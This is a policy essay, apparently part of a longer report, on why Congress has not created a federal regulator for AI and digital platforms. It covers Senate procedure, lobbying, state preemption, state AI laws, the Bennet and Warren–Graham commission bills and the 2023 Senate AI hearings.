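A bill's sponsors can skip Senate debate only if no senator objects, so any one senator can block this shortcut. In June 2024, Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, stopped a bill against AI-generated pornography made without the subject's consent, as Axios' *Catch me up* (2024) recounts. The Senate passed a new version in January 2026, during the uproar over images in which Grok had undressed people. In September 2026, Republicans objected in the same way to two AI safety bills.

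The 60-vote rule can't be the whole explanation, though. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms take reasonable care to protect minors, by 91 votes to 3. House leaders never brought it to a vote.

Similarly, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, an article for the trade publication Broadband Breakfast. The House did pass a bill on data centres' electricity costs that week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled there would be no action on AI before a six-week recess. The House then left earlier than planned, until after the election, as NPR's McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take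 action on AI, the House went home early*.

A bill's popularity therefore matters less than whether the Speaker and the majority leader want a vote on it. The Senate's 60-vote rule would be a bigger obstacle for an agency than for most of these bills, because senators would have many more reasons to object to a new body with broad powers than to a ban on fake pornography.

### Rival committees

A new agency would take work from existing agencies, and some committee chairs would lose influence over a very rich industry. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee oversees the FTC and NIST, the Judiciary Committee handles competition law and much of liability law, and other committees cover banking, health and defence. The House divides the work differently, with a separate Science Committee that also has a claim on AI and considered ten AI bills at a single meeting.

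In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to avoid the problem by involving every committee. He asked each one for ideas within its jurisdiction and predicted a legislative package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. That September he told Axios that the idea of an agency had support at his first closed forum on AI, although he did not endorse it outright. The roadmap that his Senate AI Working Group published in May 2024 left the follow-up to the committees, and no package emerged.

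House Republicans had a similar dispute in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft AI bill after long negotiations. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters he would look instead to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman for AI legislation.

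Congress overcame such rivalries to build the Department of Homeland Security out of 22 agencies in 2002 and to create the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but only after the September 11 attacks and a banking collapse, respectively. Solender similarly observes that the big bipartisan laws of 2021 and 2022 followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Harm from feeds builds up gradually and has not produced a comparable crisis.

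### Two different complaints

Both parties distrust the platforms, but for different reasons. Democrats mostly worry about harm to users and about software that discriminates in hiring, lending or housing. Republicans mostly object to what they see as platforms censoring conservative views, often under pressure from officials. If an agency were strong enough to address one party's complaints, the other party could use it for its own purposes after the next election. Since *Slaughter*, a bipartisan commission offers little reassurance, because the president can dismiss members who object.

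This mistrust hurt the Kids Online Safety Act on both sides. Johnson cited free speech when he declined to bring the bill up for a vote. Some groups on the left feared that a Republican FTC or state attorney general would use it to get material for gay teenagers taken down.

The parties' complaints still overlap most on child safety. In May 2025, with support from almost every member of Congress, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. Congress assigned enforcement to the FTC. When the parties agree, Congress has usually added duties to an existing agency because that avoids the argument over who would run a new one.

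### Competition with China

Opponents of regulation argue that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. In September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that President Xi had just announced China would do "absolutely nothing" to hinder AI. Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

The argument has some force against premarket approval of frontier models, because the most capable models have military uses and a review as long as the FDA's for drugs would be a very long delay in this industry. It is much weaker against regulating feeds and AI companions. Showing a 14-year-old posts in chronological order, for example, would not make the United States fall behind in anything that matters to its security.

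China also regulates these products more tightly than the United States does. Since March 2022 it has required platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to register influential algorithms with the government. In 2023 it added security assessments for many public chatbots. Much of this regulation serves censorship, and no American agency could copy it. But China's years of oversight make it hard to argue that any oversight of algorithms would make the United States lose the race to its main rival.

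Fear of China has even led to regulation. The harshest federal law aimed at a feed, passed in 2024, told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants to race China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and aircraft.

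### Lobbying

Technology companies are spending more on lobbying in Washington than they used to. Recent totals appear in Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying | Source |
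|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million | POGO |
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million | digi.no |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million | digi.no |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million | digi.no |

The combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia was 61 percent higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors have given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms.

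These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including copyright, data centres and chip exports, so nobody can tell how much of Meta's $5.9 million went toward preventing a regulator. The companies also disagree about regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO itself notes that some companies favour more oversight, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. IBM, which spent $5.6 million on lobbying in 2023, opposed licensing but wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm, as Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports.

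Lobbying probably helped prevent the creation of an agency, and Thomas Massie, an outgoing Kentucky Republican, doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it". But the industry would have had the advantage even with much less money, because a bill must pass through many stages and opponents of an agency can stop it at any one of them. Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the existing policy usually survived, while the side with more resources won only slightly more often than chance would predict.

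### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the main thing companies want from Congress. A company that has to follow different AI rules in California, New York and Texas would often prefer a single federal law that replaced them, even a fairly demanding one. Preemption is therefore the most valuable concession supporters of regulation can offer, and they don't want to give it up in exchange for a weak law.

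In 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2. It would have overridden much of California's privacy law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, declined to bring the bill to the floor.

In 2025 Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without offering federal regulation in return. The House put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into that year's budget bill, and Broadband Breakfast quoted Democrats calling it a "giant gift to Big Tech". Senate supporters tied the moratorium to broadband money so it would qualify as a budget measure and need only a simple majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter version with its sponsor, Ted Cruz, and then abandoned the deal. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

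That vote is good evidence that the industry can lose, since several of the largest technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium. It is weaker evidence that senators oppose preemption, because the moratorium was certain to fail once Blackburn withdrew, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Supporters later tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill and failed again.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by order, he also asked White House advisers to draft a federal law that could.

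The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 came closest to a trade. It would have placed new federal duties on developers and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed blocking state laws, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation. A commission of House Democrats said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". One of its leaders, Ted Lieu, agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but said a bill needs real consensus.

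### What California and New York have done

States have meanwhile filled part of the gap. The three rows for September 2026 in the table follow the account by Lau and colleagues.

| Law | Signed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Large frontier developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Sets similar duties and creates an office to oversee large frontier developers |
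| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | Set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors |
| California AB 1709 | September 2026 | Bars platforms from giving under-16s personalised feeds, autoplay and other features the law deems addictive |
| California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | September 2026 | Companion chatbot operators must have crisis protocols and parental controls and undergo outside child safety audits |

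New York's office will be the closest thing the country has to a dedicated AI regulator. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. But the office will deal with the largest developers and the most serious dangers, such as help with making weapons. It has no responsibility for feeds, and Dana's start-up would be far too small to come under its oversight.

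Adam's Law would have done more for Dana if she lived in California. The start-up would have needed a plan for when she wrote about hurting herself, and an outside auditor would have had some reason to check for one. AB 1709 goes further than the feed law Judge Davila upheld, because it bars personalised feeds for younger teenagers instead of leaving the choice to parents. The companies will presumably challenge it too.

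These laws make a federal agency less likely because Congress's inaction now harms residents of California and New York less, and those are two of the four states with the most House members. But the laws also make inaction more expensive for companies, which gives the industry a stronger reason to accept a federal regulator in exchange for preemption.

### The White House recommendation of March 2026

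On March 20, 2026, the White House published the outline of a law that Trump had requested from his advisers, a short list of recommendations titled *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the administration told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It wanted existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" to oversee AI in their own fields, alongside industry-led standards. Its broader reason was that the United States must lead the world in AI by removing barriers to innovation. Much of this resembles the Clinton administration's position on the internet in 1997.

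Expertise is a good reason to leave medical software to the FDA, which understands it far better than a new agency would. That reason doesn't apply to feeds and companion apps, which mostly fall outside every sector regulator's field.

The White House also asked Congress for new protections for children, including "commercially reasonable" age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm, but it did not name an agency to enforce them. Without a rulemaking body, judges would mostly have to decide case by case which age checks are reasonable. The administration warned in the same list against open-ended liability and excessive litigation, so it is unclear how it expects these protections to work.

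The administration asked Congress to preempt state laws that regulate AI development, which it called "inherently interstate", or that penalise developers for what other people do with their models. States could keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the White House would prefer Congress to block these state laws without regulating AI development itself. CSET also read the recommendations as an opening offer. The administration also wanted to ban officials from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, which CSET suggests could be an attempt to bind future administrations.

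The recommendations are not binding on Congress, but a president who opposes a new agency can veto the bill that creates it.

### The new majority and the select committee

Democrats won control of Congress in November and plan to introduce many AI bills after they take over on January 3, 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Their leaders will control the legislative calendar, which removes the obstacle that stopped the eleven House bills.

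Senator Hickenlooper wrote in a letter of November 19 that Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). With 56, they would still need at least four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes if every senator voted, including eleven Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. Creating an agency before 2029 therefore almost certainly requires Trump's consent. His consent is possible, because he has not opposed every kind of intervention. In June 2026, he talked about the government taking stakes in AI companies.

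Hickenlooper addressed the letter to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen during the contest for majority leader. He asked them to consider a select committee on AI that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" and have the resources to keep up with the technology. He also wanted a "day-one plan" to support outside testing and deal with cyberattacks and biological risks. He did not ask for a new agency or mention feeds or companion chatbots.

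Others had made similar proposals. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate panel in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted one to examine risks to children, consumers and privacy, among many other things. In the House, Lieu privately pitched a select committee to Democratic leaders. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Elissa Slotkin of Michigan prefers a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The law that created that committee also created an agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

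The main opposition to a select panel comes from people who already run committees. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against one within weeks of the election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, had released her own AI framework, which included a role for federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Committee leaders clearly want to protect their territory, but they also have a practical case, because a new committee has to hire staff and settle its powers before it can act, and the existing committees already have bills ready.

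In 2007, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming over the objections of John Dingell, the chairman of Energy and Commerce, who compared such panels to feathers on a fish. The committee could hold hearings but not write laws. The House passed a major climate bill in 2009, but Energy and Commerce produced it, and it died in the Senate. Republicans closed the select committee in 2011. A select committee on AI could avoid the same outcome if it had the power to send bills to the floor, but existing chairs are less willing to share that power than any other.

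Public opinion gives the new majority plenty of encouragement. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean almost anything from the voluntary White House accord to a ban on new models, so the 91 percent must include many people who would disagree about an agency. Such broad support makes it risky for a member of Congress to vote against every AI bill, but it puts much less pressure on members to vote for a new regulator.

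## Proposals for a commission over digital platforms

The most detailed design from members of Congress is a commission for digital platforms, modeled on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has overseen telephones and broadcasting since 1934. Senators have written two bills to create one. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote one bill, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, wrote the other. Neither has had a committee vote.

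### From search engines to platforms

The idea of a commission began with search engines. In "Federal Search Commission?" (2008), the law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued that a search engine could push a business or an opinion down its results for its own reasons, and that neither competition nor better technology was likely to stop it. Users rarely miss a page they never knew existed, so they have little reason to switch to a rival. Search companies objected that publishing a ranking formula would help spammers game it. Bracha and Pasquale thought regulation could work without exposing trade secrets, since officials can examine a formula in confidence. They argued for some regulation of rankings but did not design an agency.

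Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge extended the argument to platforms in general in a 2019 book, *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*. Public Knowledge says Bennet's bill later used concepts from the book.

In August 2020 Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, proposed a Digital Platform Agency together with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman, two former government antitrust officials. They based it on two common-law duties. Under a duty of care, a business has to look for the harm its product may do and take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under a duty to deal, a business that others depend on has to serve them on fair terms, as innkeepers and ferrymen once did. The three thought the FCC's traditional method, in which officials wrote detailed rules for a telephone monopoly, was too slow for software. They wanted industry and outside experts to help draft codes of conduct, which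 the agency would enforce.

### The platform hearings of 2019 to 2021

Senate subcommittees held several hearings on feeds in these years, which mostly established the problem without settling on a remedy. In June 2019 a Commerce subcommittee took up "persuasive technology", meaning design intended to change what people do. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, argued that platforms should owe users the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client, because platforms know far more about users than users know about them. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist, suggested letting users pick an outside company to rank their feeds. John Thune, the South Dakota Republican who chaired the subcommittee, introduced a bill that autumn to require large platforms to offer a feed that ignores personal data, and left enforcement to the FTC.

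In April 2021 a Judiciary subcommittee questioned Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Its chairman, Chris Coons of Delaware, asked YouTube to publish how often its software had recommended videos that it later removed for breaking its rules. YouTube's representative would not commit to doing so. A regulator could require such a figure every quarter, while a committee subpoena could obtain it only once. Instead of a regulator, Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar proposed a narrower measure, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give outside researchers access to platform data.

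Frances Haugen told senators on October 5, 2021, that only people who had worked inside these companies knew how to interpret their experiments. She wanted a "regulatory home" in government where former employees like her could do a tour of duty and help officials ask the right questions. She also wanted companies to lose Section 230's protection for their ranking decisions, though not for users' posts. She opposed breaking up Facebook because the smaller companies would still run the same kind of ranking system. Many of Facebook's critics in Congress saw the problem mainly as monopoly, but Haugen's argument implies that the country would need a regulator even if there were many platforms.

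At a hearing that December on "dangerous algorithms", Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who had worked at Facebook, warned that the most popular remedy, a newest-first feed, is not a neutral baseline because it rewards whoever posts most often. He wanted more randomised experiments on the effects of ranking. The newest-first experiment that Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 supports his warning.

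The day before, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had proposed to senators an industry body that would set standards for age checks, parental controls and design. Bennet's bill, which followed five months later, gives companies a similar role in drafting standards but leaves the decision to officials.

### Whom the Bennet bill would cover

Sen. Michael Bennet introduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in May 2022. Wheeler and Verveer endorsed it in a release from Bennet's office, *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022). Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a nearly identical bill in the House, then won a Senate seat and joined Bennet in sponsoring the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023*.

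The 2023 bill defines a digital platform as an online service that connects users with one another and with either sellers or the service's own products. Those products include "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes", which appears to cover a chatbot's replies. The definition excludes news organisations and small businesses, and the Small Business Administration would decide which businesses count as small.

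That definition could exclude most chatbots because it joins the two kinds of interaction with "and". A service might therefore have to provide both, and a companion app usually doesn't connect its user with anyone else. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) from Sen. Michael Bennet's office uses "or", which is probably what the sponsors meant. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would have to decide which reading is correct. Dana's start-up might well be excluded as a small business either way.

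The commission could write heavier rules for "systemically important" platforms, a label that bank regulators have used since the 2008 financial crisis. It must designate any platform that passes four tests:

- it is open to the public on one side;
- it has significant engagement among users, such as groups and shared posts;
- it does business mainly across state or national borders;
- its operations have significant nationwide economic, social or political effects.

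The commission would define the last test by rule and could consider a platform's daily users, its market power, its influence on the spread of news, the businesses that depend on it, and the harm to people it shuts out. Instagram and TikTok would pass easily. ChatGPT might fail the second test no matter how large it grows, because its users mostly talk to the software rather than to each other.

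### Commissioners, staff and money

The president would appoint five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party. Neither they nor their immediate families could own shares in a company that the commission significantly regulates. The bill does not limit the president's power to dismiss them, and since *Slaughter* such a limit would probably have no effect.

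Three members make a quorum, so the commission could still operate if a president dismissed both members of the minority party. It would avoid the paralysis that hit the Federal Election Commission, but one party would run it alone.

The commission would prioritize hiring people trained in computer science, data science and technology policy. It could also recruit unpaid engineers to watch for violations, and it would need a research office of at least 20 people. Vetted academics could study data the commission had collected from platforms. These provisions are similar to the "regulatory home" that Haugen proposed.

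The bill authorises $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million a year from fiscal 2027, which is more than the FTC's whole budget. Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending bills.

### Codes, audits and penalties

The bill's most unusual feature is an 18-member Code Council, which drafts codes of conduct and technical standards. Six members represent platforms, including at least three from systemically important platforms. Six come from non-profit groups, universities and similar backgrounds, and six are technical experts. The commission's chair appoints the members with the other commissioners' approval, and the council meets in public at least once a month.

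The Council recommends codes but cannot make them binding. After a public comment period, the commission adopts, amends or rejects each code and publishes its reasons. If the commission adopts a code, it issues a rule under the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure, without the extra steps that slow the FTC down. The commission can also write rules without the Council, and it must review each code at least every five years.

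For systemically important platforms, the bill lists possible rules on moving data between services, audits of algorithms, and public assessments of how harmful content spreads. Other rules could require that recommendation systems be "fair, transparent, and without harmful, abusive, anticompetitive, or deceptive bias". In *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), the law firm Akin Gump describes audits and risk assessments as requirements, but the bill requires only that the commission decide whether to make such rules within 180 days of the Senate confirming a third commissioner. Commissioners who oppose regulation could vote no and still comply.

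The commission's power to get information is much clearer. It could demand "full and complete information", including on data flows, from any platform it regulates, and annual reports from the systemically important ones. It could have obtained the results of the week-long Facebook experiment that Meta abandoned. It is less clear whether the commission could make Meta run a better experiment, because the text covers information and doesn't mention experiments.

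The commission could order a company to stop a violation and repay its victims, which would avoid the problem that *AMG* created for the FTC. Knowing violations would carry fines, capped each year at 15 percent of the company's global revenue. For Meta, which took in about $200 billion in 2025, the cap would be about $30 billion, six times what it paid the FTC in 2019. State attorneys general and people who claim harm could also sue under the act.

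The commission would have to sign agreements with the FTC, the FCC and the Justice Department on how to share their work, and the agencies would have to consult each other on investigations of platforms. If a systemically important platform wanted to buy a rival, the commission could recommend against the deal, and the antitrust agencies would have to give that advice "substantial weight". The antitrust agencies could rely on it to reject a merger even if the merger broke no antitrust law.

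### A complaint about a video feed

Suppose the bill has become law, five commissioners are in office, and the commission has designated a video feed as systemically important. A father finds that his 13-year-old son watches the feed until two in the morning. Each clip starts automatically when the last one ends, and the software has learned which clips keep the boy from closing the app.

A person who files a complaint with the commission doesn't have to show direct damage to themselves. The commission forwards the complaint to the company, which can make amends or answer in writing. If the company's answer doesn't satisfy the person, the commission investigates and must end the investigation with an order within 180 days of the filing.

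The Bennet bill's complaint procedure comes almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934, which let customers complain about telephone companies. The bill even retains a reference to a "licensee", although it contains no licences. But the 1934 law required telephone charges and practices to be just and reasonable, so customers had grounds for complaint as soon as it took effect. The Bennet bill lists safe algorithms among the commission's purposes but does not require companies to make their algorithms safe. If someone complains about autoplay, for example, the company can reply that nothing forbids it, and will probably win unless the commission has already written a rule against it.

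The father therefore also petitions for a code. Suppose the commission agrees to start the process 30 days later.

| Step | Time the bill allows | Day on which it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The commission considers the petition | No limit | 30 (assumed) |
| The Code Council takes feedback, drafts a code and votes | 180 to 360 days | 210 to 390 |
| The public comments on the draft | 45 to 90 days | 255 to 480 |
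| The commission decides and issues a rule | No limit | 255 at the earliest |
| The rule takes effect | Normally at least 30 days after publication | 285 at the earliest |

In this example, the Council votes 11 to 7 to recommend that platforms turn off autoplay for users under 16 and stop ranking videos for them by predicted watch time. The seven dissenting members file a minority view. The commission keeps the autoplay ban but softens the rule on ranking, which is more likely to lose in court on free speech grounds.

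Day 285 is an unlikely best case. It requires the commission to decide as soon as comments close, and comments on the Council's draft to satisfy the ordinary rulemaking procedure. A cautious commission would probably hold a second round of comments. Auditors found that federal rules took four years on average, so two years would be quick.

A provision that Bennet added in 2023 offers a faster route. It requires the commission to establish an age-appropriate design code, including a list of prohibited design features, within 180 days of the third commissioner's confirmation, though agencies often miss such deadlines. The commission can write the code itself, with the Council's help only "as appropriate", and must take public comments for at least 45 days. The father's letter will do the most good as one of those comments, if he has written it early enough.

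Once the autoplay rule is in force, the father can cite it in a complaint if the feed still plays clips automatically to his son. The commission can then order the company to stop and to pay damages. Each further day of a knowing violation is a separate offence. The company has 30 days to appeal. It could also invoke Section 230, because the bill doesn't mention that law. This defence is weak against a ban on autoplay, which is a design feature, but stronger against a rule on ranking.

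### The 2023 and 2026 versions

Bennet and Welch reintroduced the bill in May 2023, two days after OpenAI's chief executive endorsed an AI agency before the Senate. Axios reported that the new version dealt more explicitly with AI and added the design code and standards for age verification. Its definition of an algorithmic process now clearly covered software that generates content or makes decisions, as well as software that ranks posts. The bill also added audits and public risk assessments to the list of possible rules. It died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

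The two senators reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act in September 2026, with the same focus on consumers, competition and the public interest (Keith, 2026, *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’*). Lau and colleagues describe that month as dominated by argument over whether to slow frontier AI. Bennet's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes a "proposal" for a Federal Digital Commission that would review frontier models before release and could pause a release that lacked safeguards. The limit on fines is still 15 percent of global revenue.

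Those additions change the character of the plan, because reviewing frontier models before release would be premarket approval, a power the 2023 commission lacked. Premarket approval also raises free speech difficulties. The headline puts preventing catastrophic AI risk ahead of regulating big technology companies, so feeds may have become the commission's second priority.

### The Warren–Graham bill

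Warren and Graham introduced their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023. Their commission would also have five members, with no more than three from one party. The main difference is that Congress, rather than the commission, would write most of the important duties.

*Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, lists the bill's requirements. Any company that processes personal data would owe its users duties of loyalty and care, and would have to reduce harms such as bullying, discrimination and "addictive" behaviour. The bill would limit advertising targeted using personal data. Dominant platforms, such as Facebook, Google and Amazon, would have to explain their moderation rules and let users appeal. They could not favour their own products over competitors', and Amazon could not both own its marketplace and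 sell there. They would also need American owners or an American subsidiary.

Dominant platforms would also need a federal licence. A licensing office could revoke it for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed people and that the company had done nothing to correct, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things*.

| | Bennet–Welch, 2023 | Warren–Graham, 2023 |
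|---|---|---|
| Who writes the main duties | The commission, by rule | Congress, in the statute |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Systemically important platforms | Dominant platforms |
| Licence to operate | None | Required for dominant platforms |
| Heaviest penalty | Fines of up to 15 percent of yearly global revenue | Loss of the licence |
| FTC and Justice Department | Consult with the commission | Enforce the same law alongside it |
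| Senate committee | Commerce | Judiciary |

The father in Ohio would be better off under Warren and Graham's bill at first. Without waiting for a code, he could argue that the company running the feed had failed in its duty to reduce addictive behaviour. The company would answer that "addictive" is vague, and a court might take years to define it. The Bennet bill starts more slowly but could produce a precise rule on autoplay. A statute could combine the two approaches, with a few general duties that apply at once and a commission to fill in the details.

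The commission could seldom revoke a licence, although licensing looks like the strongest power in either bill. Revoking Facebook's would cut off tens of millions of Americans from their messages, groups and business pages. Regulators rarely impose penalties that hurt a company's customers so much, and the company would know that. A fine of several billion dollars is a more believable threat. The free speech objections to licensing could apply even to a licence that depends on a company's conduct.

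The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists no later action. *Bennet, Graham, Warren, Welch Urge Leader Schumer to Establish New Agency* (2024), from Sen. Michael Bennet's office, reproduces a joint letter in which the sponsors of the two bills told Schumer that "piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed". The letter presents both designs without choosing between them. That kept the coalition together but left unsettled which of the two committees would have written the law.

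### Political control of speech

Critics on the right fear that a commission would decide what Americans may say online. TheBlaze's *Democratic Sens. Bennet and Welch seek to create new federal agency* compared the plan with the Biden administration's disinformation board, which the Department of Homeland Security suspended within weeks of announcing it in 2022. Not every Republican shares this fear, since Graham sponsored the other bill.

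Bennet's bill includes a finding that federal regulation has long promoted a diversity of viewpoints "consistent with the First Amendment", but a finding doesn't limit anyone's power. Verveer praised the bill's respect for free expression. The bill leaves "harmful content" undefined, and one of the commission's purposes is a marketplace of ideas with "a diversity of views". A president's appointees could read that purpose as a reason to help their own side.

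*Moody* rules out direct orders about viewpoint, but indirect pressure is harder to stop. A commission that disliked a platform's moderation could open an investigation, demand years of records, or recommend against its next merger, and give some other reason each time. The critics are right about this risk, which the sponsors could reduce by deleting the purposes that concern opinion and listing the design features the commission may regulate.

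### Capture by the largest companies

Economists call a regulator "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Code Council raises this concern because it reserves seats for the largest platforms. The sponsors reply that the companies have only six of the 18 votes, and that no recommendation is binding until the commission approves it. The companies would need the votes of four other members to win a majority.

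Those four might not be hard to find. The technical experts cannot work for a significantly regulated company while they serve, but the bill allows them to leave one the week before they start and join one the week after they finish. The same applies to Haugen's tour of duty. A regulator that wants people who understand ranking systems has to hire many of them from the companies that run those systems, and some will want to go back.

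The companies could also gain from delay, because the Council cannot vote until 180 days after the process starts, even if its members agree sooner. Commissioners can avoid this wait by writing the rule themselves, and if they never did, that would be a fairly reliable sign of capture. The bill provides one later check, an outside panel that would recommend after five years whether the commission should continue. The two parties' leaders in Congress would choose equal numbers of the panel's members, and the president would pick two more.

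Expensive rules can also protect large companies, because start-ups have fewer lawyers to deal with them. Bennet's bill exempts small platforms and requires the commission to adjust its rules to a company's size. This addresses competition well but safety poorly, since a small company's companion app can harm a teenager as badly as a large company's.

### Overlap with the FTC

The FTC already polices deception and unfairness on platforms, so a company could face two agencies over the same feature, or three under the Warren–Graham bill. A new rule might also conflict with a consent order that binds the company for another 15 years. Both bills provide for cooperation, but agreements between agencies do not determine which one prevails when they disagree.

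Sen. Michael Bennet's office argued in a one-page summary in 2023 that the FTC and the Justice Department lack expert staff, cover the whole economy and have mostly acted after problems occurred. The FTC's record supports all three complaints. Bennet told Axios in September 2023 that a dedicated agency could take a "common-law regulatory approach", developing rules over time by learning from each case, as courts do.

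The reply doesn't quite prove that the country needs a new body, because Congress could instead give the FTC the ordinary rulemaking procedure for platforms, several hundred engineers and the $500 million a year. A 2022 House bill proposed something similar, a platform bureau inside the FTC (Hendrix, 2022, *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*). Expanding the FTC would be quicker than setting up an agency and would avoid most of the overlap. But the bureau would answer to commissioners who also handle mergers, scams and funeral prices, and they could move its engineers to other work whenever feeds were no longer in the news.

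## What the Senate's AI hearings said about an agency

In May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, the head of OpenAI asked the Senate for a new regulator. Senators and witnesses returned to the idea several times over the next three years. In 2023 they talked mostly about licences and tests before release, but by September 2026 lawsuits had become the leading remedy.

### Three positions in May 2023

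On May 16, 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. The committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists 13 senators present, four of them from outside the subcommittee.

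Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on where the threshold for licensing would lie. Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he would rather use capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents or the ability to persuade or manipulate people and change what they do or believe. The second comes close to describing what a feed or a companion chatbot can do. But Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for the models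 available then.

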